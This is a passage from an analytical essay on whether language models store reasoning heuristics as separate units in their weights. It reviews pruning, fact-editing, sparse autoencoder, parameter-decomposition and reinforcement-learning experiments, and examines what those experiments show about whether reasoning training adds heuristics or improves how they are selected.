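The targeted deletions did less harm than random ones at first, but the difference disappeared with enough further training. In one pair of models, each had half its neurons and a fifth of its residual stream dimensions removed. After 5,365 steps, the model with targeted deletions had returned to the original model's loss of about 1.3, and the model with random deletions had a loss of 1.301. Michaud and colleagues infer that Llama has no distinct sets of "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least none that their scores could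 identify.

The scores are a weak point because they are quick estimates based on gradients. When Michaud and colleagues compared them with the measured effects of deletion, the correlation (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual stream dimensions, so the targeted deletions of dimensions were close to random. Predicting Python also takes many abilities, from matching brackets to guessing what a function is for, and such a test could easily miss a few hundred neurons for one heuristic. In the arithmetic experiments, where nobody retrained the model, removing selected neurons did far more harm than removing random ones. Michaud and colleagues also didn't test what else the narrowed models could still do, so the experiment shows that the ability to predict code is robust, but not how far it overlaps with other abilities.

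### Where a fact is and where an edit works

If a model stores a rule in one place, edits to the rule should work best there. Hase and colleagues found evidence against this, at least for facts, because tracing results didn't predict where an edit works. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J gets right, then used ROME to write a false answer into one layer at a time and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for that layer.

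At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, edits succeeded slightly less well for facts that tracing located there more strongly (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, tracing results and editing success were barely related. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8 per cent.

ROME's average score in GPT-J was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, including ordinary training of one or five layers, and with other goals, including erasing a fact, the closest counterpart to removing a heuristic. Across all of these, tracing explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation. It helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer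 even though noise had corrupted the subject's name, which is the same situation that tracing creates.

They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others, so an edit to layer 6 could replace a fact stored in layers 16 to 20. The finding weakens a common argument for stored units, which is that if intervening in one place changes a behaviour, the behaviour was stored there. But it doesn't show that facts are spread through the network. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) later examined the same problem.

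An edit that only outweighs a bad heuristic leaves it in the weights, where it may take effect again in a context the edit doesn't reach. Hase and colleagues worked only with short factual prompts and whole layers, so their result may not carry over to rules of reasoning. But a heuristic that involves many layers can be edited in even more places, so there is little reason to expect edits to be more informative about its location than they are for facts.

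### Compensation after a removal

Removing part of a network reveals only the functions that the remaining parts can't replace. Sometimes another part was already doing the same job, as when several neurons promote the same range of results. A later layer that reads the altered residual stream may also compensate during the same run by writing more than usual of what is missing. If training continues, the network can rebuild what it lost, as the pruned Llama did.

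This makes partial losses hard to interpret. Llama3-8B still solved about two thirds of the problems after losing all the neurons for one arithmetic rule. A defender of stored units could say that backups had taken over, but a defender of distributed dispositions could reply that a rule with backups throughout the network is what they mean by a disposition.

Removing several parts together can help to show whether a heuristic is a stored unit with copies or a disposition spread through the network. Suppose that removing part A cuts the odds of the right answer to a third, and that removing part B does the same. If the two work independently, removing both should cut the odds to about a ninth. If B fills in for A, removing both should do more harm than that. An experimenter can keep removing parts until the behaviour disappears. The heuristic was a stored unit with copies if this takes only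 a handful of removals and other abilities survive, but not if it requires damaging the whole model.

### A mixture of strategies without a switch

Models' written solutions provide another kind of evidence. In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) studied problems that have one right answer but several good methods. For example, a solver can add 3, 7, 2 and 8 from left to right (3 + 7 = 10, 10 + 2 = 12, 12 + 8 = 20) or in pairs (3 + 7 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10, 10 + 10 = 20). Altabaa and Lafferty describe a model that alternates between such methods as an entangled mixture of strategies. The text shows which method the model used, but the model has no separate variable that an experimenter could read to identify the method or set to choose it.

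They tried to add one. If $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model writes solution $y$ to problem $x$, the goal is to rewrite it as

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) \approx \int r(z \mid x)\, g(y \mid x, z)\, dz$$

Here $z$ is a short list of numbers meant to represent the strategy. The router $r$ chooses a value of $z$ for the problem, and the generator $g$ uses that value to write a solution. Both $r$ and $g$ are the original model with small trainable additions.

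The usual way of training such a system fails because the generator can ignore $z$ and still reproduce the original model perfectly. Altabaa and Lafferty therefore used a training objective that gives extra weight to tokens where the original model is uncertain, so the generator gains most by using $z$ to predict them. In the example, both strategies begin with 3 + 7 = 10, and the next number, 10 or 2, shows which strategy the model is using. After that, much of the solution follows from what the model has already written. When Altabaa and Lafferty reversed the weighting to emphasise predictable tokens, $z$ matched the strategies less well.

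They tested the method on six kinds of problem, including sorting, base conversion and the addition of three-digit numbers, with three strategies for each. They used versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first trained on solutions that used the strategies equally often. To check whether $z$ had a stable meaning, they took the router's value for one problem, reused it on another problem of the same kind, and compared the strategies. Two unrelated solutions would use the same strategy about a third of the time. The models wrote valid solutions with both the new objective and the standard one. With the new objective, the same value tended to produce the same strategy across problems, whereas with the standard objective $z$ had little to do with the strategy.

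However, when one model learned all six kinds of problem, the same region of $z$ could stand for merge sort in one kind and for adding in pairs in another. A simple classifier could identify the strategy from $z$ only if it was also given the kind of problem. The model thus learned a separate mapping from $z$ to strategies for each kind of problem, rather than a general strategy, such as "split the problem into parts", that worked across all of them.

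Altabaa and Lafferty show that strategies are entangled in the model's answers, which doesn't imply that they are entangled in the weights. A model that stored three separate procedures and chose between them at random could also give mixed answers. A simple classifier could also identify the strategy from the original model's activations in many places. It did best where the solution itself showed the strategy, and there it may only have picked up what the model had already written. The models had no ready-made mechanism for choosing a strategy and needed additional training to gain one, which is narrower evidence against stored units.

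### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Researchers who expect features to overlap in a network often separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature, and one that is active whenever a model tests a small case could be part of a stored heuristic.

However, the dictionary also depends on the autoencoder's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the seed, which sets those weights. For a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of 131,000 directions, two seeds had only 30 per cent of their features in common. The effect appeared in three language models and with several types of autoencoder. Paulo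 and Belrose conclude that such a dictionary is useful for describing activations, but they caution against treating it as a complete list of the features a model uses.

Small autoencoders trained on whole sentences are much more stable, with about 93 per cent of features shared across seeds. With only a few categories, there are probably fewer equally good ways to divide the material. But a category broad enough to appear in every training run may cover more than one heuristic.

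In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues examined which features fail to recur across runs. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording. But groups of them covered the same few dimensions in every run, and the autoencoders divided those dimensions differently. Similarly, two surveyors can map the same field with different axes, one using north and east, the other north-east and north-west.

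The 30 per cent figure is therefore a reason to be cautious about using this method to study heuristics. A researcher who finds a "small case" feature with one seed can't yet call it a part of the model, but its absence with another seed doesn't show that the heuristic is distributed. A small group of dimensions may be what recurs across seeds, and the group would then be the better candidate for a unit.

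### Units that don't match neurons

The main reply to this case is that these experiments looked for units in the wrong places. Neurons, attention heads and layers are parts of a design that engineers chose before training. As Egan's argument allows, a rule could be spread over all of them and still be a separate part of the weights. Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for such parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) applied an early version to toy models, where they already knew what the method should find. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then decomposed a whole language model, though a very small one with four layers and 67 million parameters.

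The method rewrites each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each piece $c$ detects one direction $V_c$ in the incoming activations and writes one direction $U_c$ in response. It resembles a neuron with its key and value, except that it can involve every neuron or attention head in the layer. A matrix can be cut into such pieces in endless ways, so the method needs a way to choose among them. For every token, a helper network gives each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1 and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. An essential piece, with $g_c = 1$, stays unchanged, while one with $g_c = 0$ can be partly or fully removed. Training also keeps the number of important pieces as low as possible.

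The unimportant pieces must be removable in any combination. Otherwise, the method could create a separate piece for every sentence in the training text, mark only that piece as important for its sentence, and reproduce the model perfectly without showing how it works. The requirement prevents this because pieces created for other sentences could be switched on at any time, which would corrupt the output. Training searches for the combinations that corrupt it most.

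Bushnaq and colleagues found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average token needed 205, or 2.1 per cent. They repeated the decomposition with the maximum number of pieces set at between half and four times the original. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by the count they used for that test, whereas the dictionaries of comparable methods that work on activations grew as the maximum rose. This answers one worry about sparse autoencoders, that the number of features depends more on the size of the dictionary than on the model.

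Most of the pieces in attention layers were spread over several heads. One pair of pieces made the model attend to the tokens just before the current one. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed this attention in every head that substantially attended to those tokens, and removing others of its kind had no such effect. The pair can be removed as a unit even though it is spread over several heads, but it is active on nearly every token, so it is part of the model's general machinery.

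### Brackets and emoticons

The closest thing to a heuristic in the study is a rule for closing brackets. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the model a prompt that opens an angle bracket and lists two letters, u and v. The model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one important piece lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. If the two pieces work independently, their separate effects on the odds imply a combined result of about 0.048, so neither seems to fill in for the other. The model shifted probability to other closing marks, such as a round bracket, as if it had kept the information that something had to close but lost the information about which mark to use.

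Other figures from the same example support the distributed view. Bushnaq and colleagues found a set of 14 pieces that predicts the closing bracket when everything else is off. The set fails completely when other pieces are switched partly back on in combinations found by a search for damaging ones. A set that still works under this test is much larger, with 162 pieces for a shorter version of the prompt that stops after the u. Many of these pieces also respond to other brackets, quotation marks or mathematical text.

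The decomposition as a whole has the same weakness. Using only the important pieces for each token raised the model's loss from 2.71 to at least 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. With all the pieces in place the loss was 2.72, so the "unimportant" pieces must together contribute substantially to the model's predictions. A longer search for damaging combinations also found sets of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal wrecked the output. Bushnaq and colleagues expect better methods to improve on this, but they doubt that complete robustness is desirable, because a thorough search can exploit faint interference that never matters in practice.

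They also used the pieces to change a rule by hand. In the third of the model's four layers, six pieces were active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, and hardly at all on the same character elsewhere. They edited the output of one of the six so that it strongly promotes the letter "o", and the model then tended to finish emoticons as surprised faces. They also trained small updates to the same matrix to produce this change. An update trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed unrelated text more. An update trained on 947 examples disturbed both less.

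The edit does change a narrow rule, and it affects the character in some contexts but not in others. But Bushnaq and colleagues admit that the example is "cherry picked", because the model seemed to have a few pieces just for emoticons. The edit also has the problem that Hase and colleagues described. It changed one piece and left the other five intact, so the new signal may have outweighed theirs. Removing all six and checking that the model could still use colons in ordinary text would be a better test of whether the rule is a stored unit.

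Related methods have been applied to larger models, but with narrower results. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes one matrix from each of three models, the largest of which is Qwen-3-8B. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) goes up to Qwen3.5-27B and finds smaller circuits than comparable methods at the same accuracy, but replacing a whole model this way requires further training, which could rearrange what the model had learned.

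The counterargument from parameter decomposition doesn't yet cover the heuristics that started the dispute, because it rests on a model with 67 million parameters that can close brackets but can't plan a route or test a conjecture on a small case. To get closer to those heuristics, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing only the difference between a model's weights before and after further training. Applied to a base model and the thinking model made from it, this could show whether learning to reason at length adds a few new pieces or adjusts many old ones.

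## Whether reasoning training adds heuristics or improves their selection

Training a model to reason at length can greatly improve its mathematics, and at least three things could explain the gain. Suppose a base model fails a problem about handshakes at a large party, but after training it tries a party of three, finds the pattern and solves the problem. Training may have added the heuristic "check a small case first". The base model may instead have already had the heuristic, and training taught it when to apply it. Or training may have improved a general skill, such as tracking intermediate results over a long solution, so that the model now correctly completes a check it used to get wrong.

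Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, argue that reasoning training improves the selection of heuristics rather than adding new ones, but only for models trained in one particular way. They say these models learn "reasoning heuristics", meaning rules for when to start a given kind of reasoning step. "Selection rules" is a less confusing name, since the step may itself be a heuristic.

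### Learning from rewards and learning from a teacher

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. If $R(y)$ is 1 when solution $y$ to problem $x$ is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the weights $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after the earlier ones. This makes correct solutions more likely. Many methods also compare each reward with the average for the same problem, which makes wrong solutions less likely. Either way, the model learns only from solutions it wrote itself.

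In distillation, a student model learns to predict a stronger teacher model's solutions token by token. The teacher may use steps that the student would rarely have tried, so distillation has a more obvious way to add new heuristics.

Venhoff and colleagues compared nine pairs of models, each with a base model and a thinking model. Four of the thinking models belong to the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) family, made by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5 base models. Another four were trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B had both kinds of training.

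### Building a hybrid of two models

Venhoff and colleagues first looked for the kinds of reasoning step each thinking model takes. They collected the model's solutions to exam questions in many subjects, averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. The final autoencoders had only 5 to 15 directions, which makes them much more stable across seeds than the usual large ones. Another language model read the sentences that activated each direction most and gave it a name, such as "Problem Decomposition", "Answer Declaration" or "Case-by-Case Evaluation". To check the names, a person independently named the 15 directions of one model, and 8 names matched fully and 6 partly.

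The second step was to train one vector per behaviour in the base model. Venhoff and colleagues ran the thinking model's solutions through the base model and marked each token that the base model would not have chosen. The autoencoder assigned a behaviour $c$ to each of these positions. They then adjusted the vectors $V_c$ until adding them made the base model more likely to predict the thinking model's token. A small extra network sets the strength $\alpha$, so the residual stream $h$ becomes

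$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha(h, c)\,V_c$$

These vectors therefore result from optimisation, unlike steering vectors that are differences between averages.

The third step was to generate a solution with a hybrid of the two models. At each step, both models predict the next token from the text so far. If their predictions match, the hybrid outputs that token. If they differ, the autoencoder selects a behaviour from the thinking model's activations, and the base model generates the token with that behaviour's vector added.

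Recovery is the share of the score gap between the two original models that the hybrid closes. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5 per cent, ORZ-32B 97.2 per cent and their hybrid 95.5 per cent, a recovery of about 94 per cent. The other two tests use harder competition problems. One is MATH500, and the other is a set of 1,000 questions from the same collection that are in neither MATH500 nor the training data.

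| Thinking model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Further questions | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83% | 95% | 107% | 5–7% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71% | 83% | 88% | 5–9% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 88% | 50% | 49% | 6–7% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% | 49% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | −3% | 6% | −9% | 12–16% |
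| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | −3% | 1% | −6% | 13–18% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 22% | 18% | 15% | 13–15% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 32% | 15% | 13% | 23–24% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29% | 14% | 16% | 22–29% |

The hybrids recover an average of 76 per cent of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11 per cent for distilled models, but the four distilled models alone average about 8.5 per cent, and the average reaches 11 only if QwQ-32B is included. The last three 32-billion-parameter thinking models are the fairest comparison because they all come from Qwen2.5-32B and have similar scores. The hybrid with ORZ-32B closed far more of the gap than the other two, although it steered fewer tokens.

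Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation also changes the behaviours. One of their examples asks for the largest possible value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$ if $ax^2+bx+c$ stays between −1 and 1 for every $x$ from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-32B gets this wrong on its own. With steering on about 12 per cent of its tokens, the hybrid model first arrives at 1, writes that this seems too low, tries $a = 8$, $b = -8$ and $c = 1$, and correctly answers 17.

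### How much comes from the thinking model

The thinking model contributes more to the hybrid than timing. It reads the whole text and proposes a token at every position, so the hybrid can detect exactly where the base model's next token would differ from the thinking model's. Locating these differences can be nearly enough to identify the right token.

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) measured how often reinforcement learning changes a model's top-ranked token. They had the base model write solutions to MATH-500 problems and recorded the trained model's top-ranked token at each position. In four pairs of base and trained models, the two models' top tokens differed at 1 to 4 per cent of positions. One pair, Qwen2.5-7B and ORZ-7B, also appears in the hybrid experiment. Where the top tokens differed, the trained model's token had an average rank between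 2.1 and 2.4 in the base model, depending on the pair. The best possible rank at these positions is 2, so the trained model's top token was usually the base model's second choice. A hybrid that skipped the base model's first choice at every such position might therefore do well without any vectors.

Venhoff and colleagues didn't test this, but they ran other controls using the hybrids with ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B. The full method recovered about 77 per cent of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. When they kept the disagreement signal but chose behaviours at random, recovery fell to between 20 and 28 per cent. When they replaced the trained vectors with random directions, the hybrids did worse than the base models. The choice of behaviour and the direction of its vector therefore both matter. But a random direction could disrupt the model, so the random-direction control can't show how much of the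 gap the disagreement signal would recover on its own.

The vectors could also carry information about content. Training them directly on the thinking model's tokens favours any direction that makes those tokens more likely, whether or not it starts the named behaviour. The extra network that sets the vectors' strength is much larger than the vectors themselves, with about 790,000 weights for a base model whose residual stream has 1,536 dimensions. It outputs only one number at each position, and Venhoff and colleagues showed that it recovers nothing when both the behaviours and the directions are random. But with the real vectors, it could still help determine whether the base model outputs its second or third most likely token.

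A fairer test of the selection rule would train it on the thinking model and then use it without that model. The base model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible tokens, might help. Akgül and colleagues found that this entropy was about 8 to 13 times as high where the base and trained models disagreed. When they used entropy alone to decide where to insert the trained model's token, the base model matched the trained model exactly in one pair and improved substantially in the others. The trained model still supplied the tokens, so this result shows only that the base model's entropy can identify where a choice matters.

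### What the missing half could be

The hybrid's recovery of the gap averages 76 per cent but varies with the type of problem. With the two larger ORZ models, it recovers about 90 per cent of the gap on school problems but only 49 to 60 per cent on competition problems. On the further questions, training raised Qwen2.5-32B from 65.7 to 95.9 per cent, while the hybrid reached 80.6 per cent, so the vectors and the selection rule account for only about half of the gain. The rest could come from new heuristics, more reliable execution of old ones, or finer choices than a selection from 15 broad behaviours allows.

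Some of the gain on GSM8K may have little to do with reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues gave the base models a bare question-and-answer prompt but also told the thinking models to reason step by step. Akgül and colleagues measured 83.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B on the same test, 14 points above its score in the hybrid experiment. A vector that makes the model lay out its steps or finish with a clear answer could close part of such a gap without selecting any heuristic.

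Most of the behaviours are also too broad to count as heuristics. In the hybrid with ORZ-32B, calculation triggered steering most often, and problem decomposition was also common on GSM8K. Nearly every mathematics problem needs calculation, whereas a heuristic such as checking a small case suits only some. If training teaches a model to calculate where it used to guess, the model has learned a selection rule, but that rule looks much like general skill.

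### What low recovery says about distilled models

The low figures for distilled models don't prove that distillation adds new behaviours, because the method of finding vectors might work less well for these models, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. Their data give some reason to suspect this. In the hybrid with R1-Distill-14B, restating the problem and remarks about the model's own thinking account for almost all the steering (65 and 35 per cent on GSM8K). Distillation also teaches a student the teacher's wording. If many disagreements concern wording, vectors trained on them will partly capture style.

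The best evidence for a real change comes from Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-8B. In earlier experiments on the same pair, the base model had a direction for backtracking but didn't backtrack when researchers strengthened it. The hybrid's failure with this pair fits the idea that distillation changed how the model responds to such signals. However, both experiments depend on adding vectors, so they could be misleading for the same reason.

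Recovery is higher in larger distilled models, and Venhoff and colleagues suggest that larger base models already have more of the teacher's behaviours. If so, the same training could add a heuristic to a small model but only improve its selection in a large one.

### Few changed weights, spread everywhere

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of ten models before and after training. Four were trained by reinforcement learning and six by related methods that train on preferences. Across these models, 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights stayed the same. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large model trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher's solutions, 86 per cent stayed the same. Training on written solutions left only 6 to 15 per cent of weights the same.

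They also repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models performed as well as the originals or better, and at least 90 per cent of their weights had the same values as in the originals. Changing a small part of the network was evidently enough to produce the gain.

That part is spread across the network, however, and nearly every weight matrix changed to a similar extent. The changes also had almost full rank, so they could affect a layer's output in nearly every direction. If training had added one narrow rule, the changes would more likely have been confined to a few layers or directions.

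Much of the apparent stability comes from rounding. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) estimates that a change is lost if it is smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, so a weight of 0.5 must move by roughly 0.002 before its stored value changes. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted the changes with a test suited to this format and found that 36 to 92 per cent of weights had stayed the same after reinforcement learning. When they raised the learning rate, so that fewer changes were lost to rounding, most of the sparsity disappeared.

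Zhu and colleagues also compared five models trained from the same starting model on different data with different reinforcement learning methods. In one matrix in the middle of the network, an average of 58 per cent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43 per cent expected by chance. They conclude that the original model largely determines where changes become visible, whatever the training data. This weakens the case that the changed weights are where a new heuristic is stored, because if they were, learning to write code and learning mathematics should change clearly different weights.

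*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the number of changed weights grows as reinforcement learning continues, while accuracy fluctuates. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, the two models with especially long training had the fewest unchanged weights, 36 and 38 per cent. Short runs may therefore underestimate how much a longer run would change.

### Thirteen numbers

Another approach is to limit how much training can change. LoRA, a common method, leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains only a small addition:

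$$W' = W + AB$$

$A$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $B$ is a short, wide one. At rank one, $A$ is a single column and $B$ is a single row, so the addition responds to one input direction and writes one output direction, much like a single neuron with its key and value.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, added a rank-1 LoRA to each of 448 weight matrices in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and trained these additions on 1,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They achieved 73 to 90 per cent of the gain from training the whole model on the same data. On AIME problems, accuracy rose from 23 to 50 per cent, compared with 60 per cent after full training. Training on another model's solutions is a form of distillation, so the result complicates the idea that distillation rebuilds a model's reasoning mechanisms. If distillation did add new behaviours here, most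 of their benefit could be obtained by training a number of parameters equal to less than 0.03 per cent of the model's weights.

Some of the additions were active on recognisable text, such as the word "Wait" and letters that stand for variables. About 22 per cent had one clear meaning, a share similar to that of ordinary neurons. But when Ward, Riechers and Shai tried to steer the model with these additions, the results were inconclusive, and they saw little effect until they used strengths more than 50 times the normal level. The additions looked interpretable, but this doesn't show that each one carries a heuristic that can be triggered separately.

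Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained values much further. Their method breaks each weight matrix down into its main directions, given by the matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$, and trains a short list of numbers $v_i$ to recombine them:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

The matrices $P_i$ are random and stay fixed, and many weight matrices can share the same numbers $v_i$. Reinforcement learning that adjusted only 13 such numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76 to 91 per cent. Adjusting the same 13 numbers through supervised training on written solutions raised it to 83 per cent.

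Thirteen numbers in 16-bit format take up 26 bytes, about as much as the text "check a small case first". That is hardly enough to store the steps of a new method for solving word problems, so the numbers must change how the model uses what it already has. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for instance towards longer solutions.

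Each shared number in this change alters many matrices, so its effects extend through the network, like those of the aggression setting in the badly tuned chess program. The change is therefore not a small stored rule, even though it consists of only a few numbers. A rank-one addition is easy to remove only because the experimenters kept it separate from the start, and removing it takes away at once everything it learned. Ordinary training is not restricted this way and could put the same improvement somewhere else.

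The restricted updates don't contradict the full-rank changes that Mukherjee and colleagues found, because a restricted update can be enough to improve reasoning even if unrestricted training changes more. Akgül and colleagues, for example, copied the effect of reinforcement learning into a rank-32 addition with less than 0.5% as many parameters as the model, using only 100 problems. The original training may have made many changes that the improvement didn't need.

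The 13-number result has limits. In a second set-up in the same paper, the model scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K before training and 91.8 after, a gain of under 4 points instead of 15. Across six mathematics tests, the model gained 9.8 points, about two thirds of the 14.9 it gained from full training. Llama models improved less with so few numbers, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

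Small additions aren't always enough outside mathematics either. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), Qwen3-8B solved 11.8 per cent of a set of logic and other puzzles after reinforcement learning with a rank-8 LoRA, and 19.1 per cent after full training. With another kind of small addition, it solved 20.6 per cent. The form of the addition may matter more than its size, though each figure comes from a single run.

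### The claim about the attention output projection

In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (NeurIPS 2025), Shao and Wu propose that one type of matrix, the output projection in each attention layer, is mainly responsible for reasoning. This matrix combines the attention heads' outputs and writes the result to the residual stream.

One study compared base models with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the pairs with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the output projections had changed at least twice as much as any other type of matrix. Replacing only the output projections of the 1.5-billion-parameter base model with those of its distilled version raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 6.7 to 20 per cent, close to the distilled model's 23.3 per cent. Accuracy fell to zero when the other attention matrices or the feed-forward layers were replaced instead.

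The transplant's apparent success rests on few problems. The 2024 AIME has 30 questions, so the improvement is from two correct answers to six. In models with 7 billion parameters, the same replacement made solutions longer but no more accurate. Shao and Wu suggest that the transplanted matrices no longer fitted the rest of the larger model, which would also limit how portable they are.

For larger models, the researchers trained some parts and kept the others fixed. Training the output projections of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, along with the layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token probabilities, raised its score on MATH500 from 83.6 to 89.0 per cent, compared with 90.6 per cent after full training. Training failed when those token layers were kept fixed, but training them alone lowered the score to 75.6 per cent, so the output projections contributed to the gain. The researchers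 did not test training only the feed-forward layers, which might have worked just as well.

Other results conflict over which parts of the network hold the improvement. Akgül and colleagues report that a small addition to the output projections alone scores within a few points of one spread over all the attention matrices. But when Ward, Riechers and Shai removed the attention parts of their rank-one additions, the model still did better than before training. Removing the feed-forward parts lowered its scores sharply, and on one of three tests it did worse than before training.

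These findings are compatible if changes to any of several parts of a model can produce the gain. Training would then improve reasoning through whichever parts it can change, just as editing a fact can succeed in a different layer from the one where tracing locates it. If so, changing the output projection can improve reasoning, but this doesn't show that the model stores heuristics there.

### Can training go beyond what the base model could write?

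If reinforcement learning only improves selection, a base model should be able to write the trained model's solutions, just less often. Researchers test this by letting both models try each problem $k$ times. If the chance of a correct answer is $p$ on every attempt, the chance of at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose the base model solves problem A on 5 per cent of attempts and problem B on 2 per cent, while the trained model solves A on 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model's average success rate is 45 per cent and the base model's is 3.5 per cent. With 200 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only A.

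*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that, across several model families and tests, trained models solved more problems than base models when both had one attempt, but fewer when both had many. It concluded that the trained models' reasoning paths were all present in the base models, and that training narrowed the range of problems a model could solve.

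Akgül and colleagues added support for this view in 2026. At at least 99.88 per cent of positions, the trained model's preferred token was among the base model's top five. Inserting the trained model's token at every disagreement gave exactly the trained model's accuracy, but this was guaranteed because both models always chose their most likely token, so the corrected text was identical to the trained model's. It is more informative that so few corrections were needed and that random ones didn't help.

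Their stronger evidence is a training method that avoids reinforcement learning. They sampled 20 solutions to each of 50 problems that the base model sometimes solved. At the positions where the model was most uncertain, they made tokens from correct solutions more likely and tokens from wrong solutions less likely. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 29.8 to 50.2 per cent on MATH-500, slightly above the 49.6 per cent of a version trained with reinforcement learning on about 8,000 problems. Fifty problems are unlikely to teach a model many new heuristics. But the method fell short of reinforcement learning on OlympiadBench, where it brought Qwen2.5-7B to 41.1 per cent, while ORZ-7B scored 45.4.

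The opposing view is that training can enable a model to produce solutions in practice that the base model could produce only in theory. Suppose a solution depends on ten decisions, and the base model makes each one correctly 30 per cent of the time. It will get all ten right about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises each chance to 95 per cent, the model will succeed on about 60 per cent of attempts, even though the base model could already make every decision correctly some of the time.

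Reinforcement learning can't start from a problem the model always fails, because the reward is always zero and the model has nothing to learn from. But the model may learn to solve such a problem in stages. If practice on easier problems raises its chance of getting each of ten steps right to 50 per cent, it will solve the hard problem about once in 1,000 attempts and can learn from those successes. Controlled experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue in 2025, which Akgül and colleagues cite, support a limited version of this view. Reinforcement learning produced genuine gains, but only on problems that were difficult for the model but not out of reach.

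Counting successes over many attempts can also overestimate the base model's reasoning ability. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right answer about 63 per cent of the time. A correct answer is evidence of an existing heuristic only if the solution uses that heuristic.

The token counts are also consistent with training adding new steps. A rate of 0.12 per cent is about one token in 830, so a long solution could contain one or two such tokens, and one that starts a check on a small case can change the rest of the solution. Akgül and colleagues also counted disagreements only along solutions that the base model wrote, so their figures don't show how unlikely the trained model's own solutions would be under the base model after the two diverge.

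## Whether heuristics sit with memorized facts or with general reasoning

A heuristic such as "the result must lie between 150 and 180" resembles a fact because it is specific and useless for most texts. It also resembles a reasoning ability because it helps with problems that never appeared in the training data. If a model keeps its facts apart from its reasoning, a heuristic could belong with either or fall somewhere between. Researchers have looked for this separation in the weights, the training documents and the activations, and they disagree on whether arithmetic, the best-studied case, belongs with facts or with reasoning.

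### Directions that many inputs share

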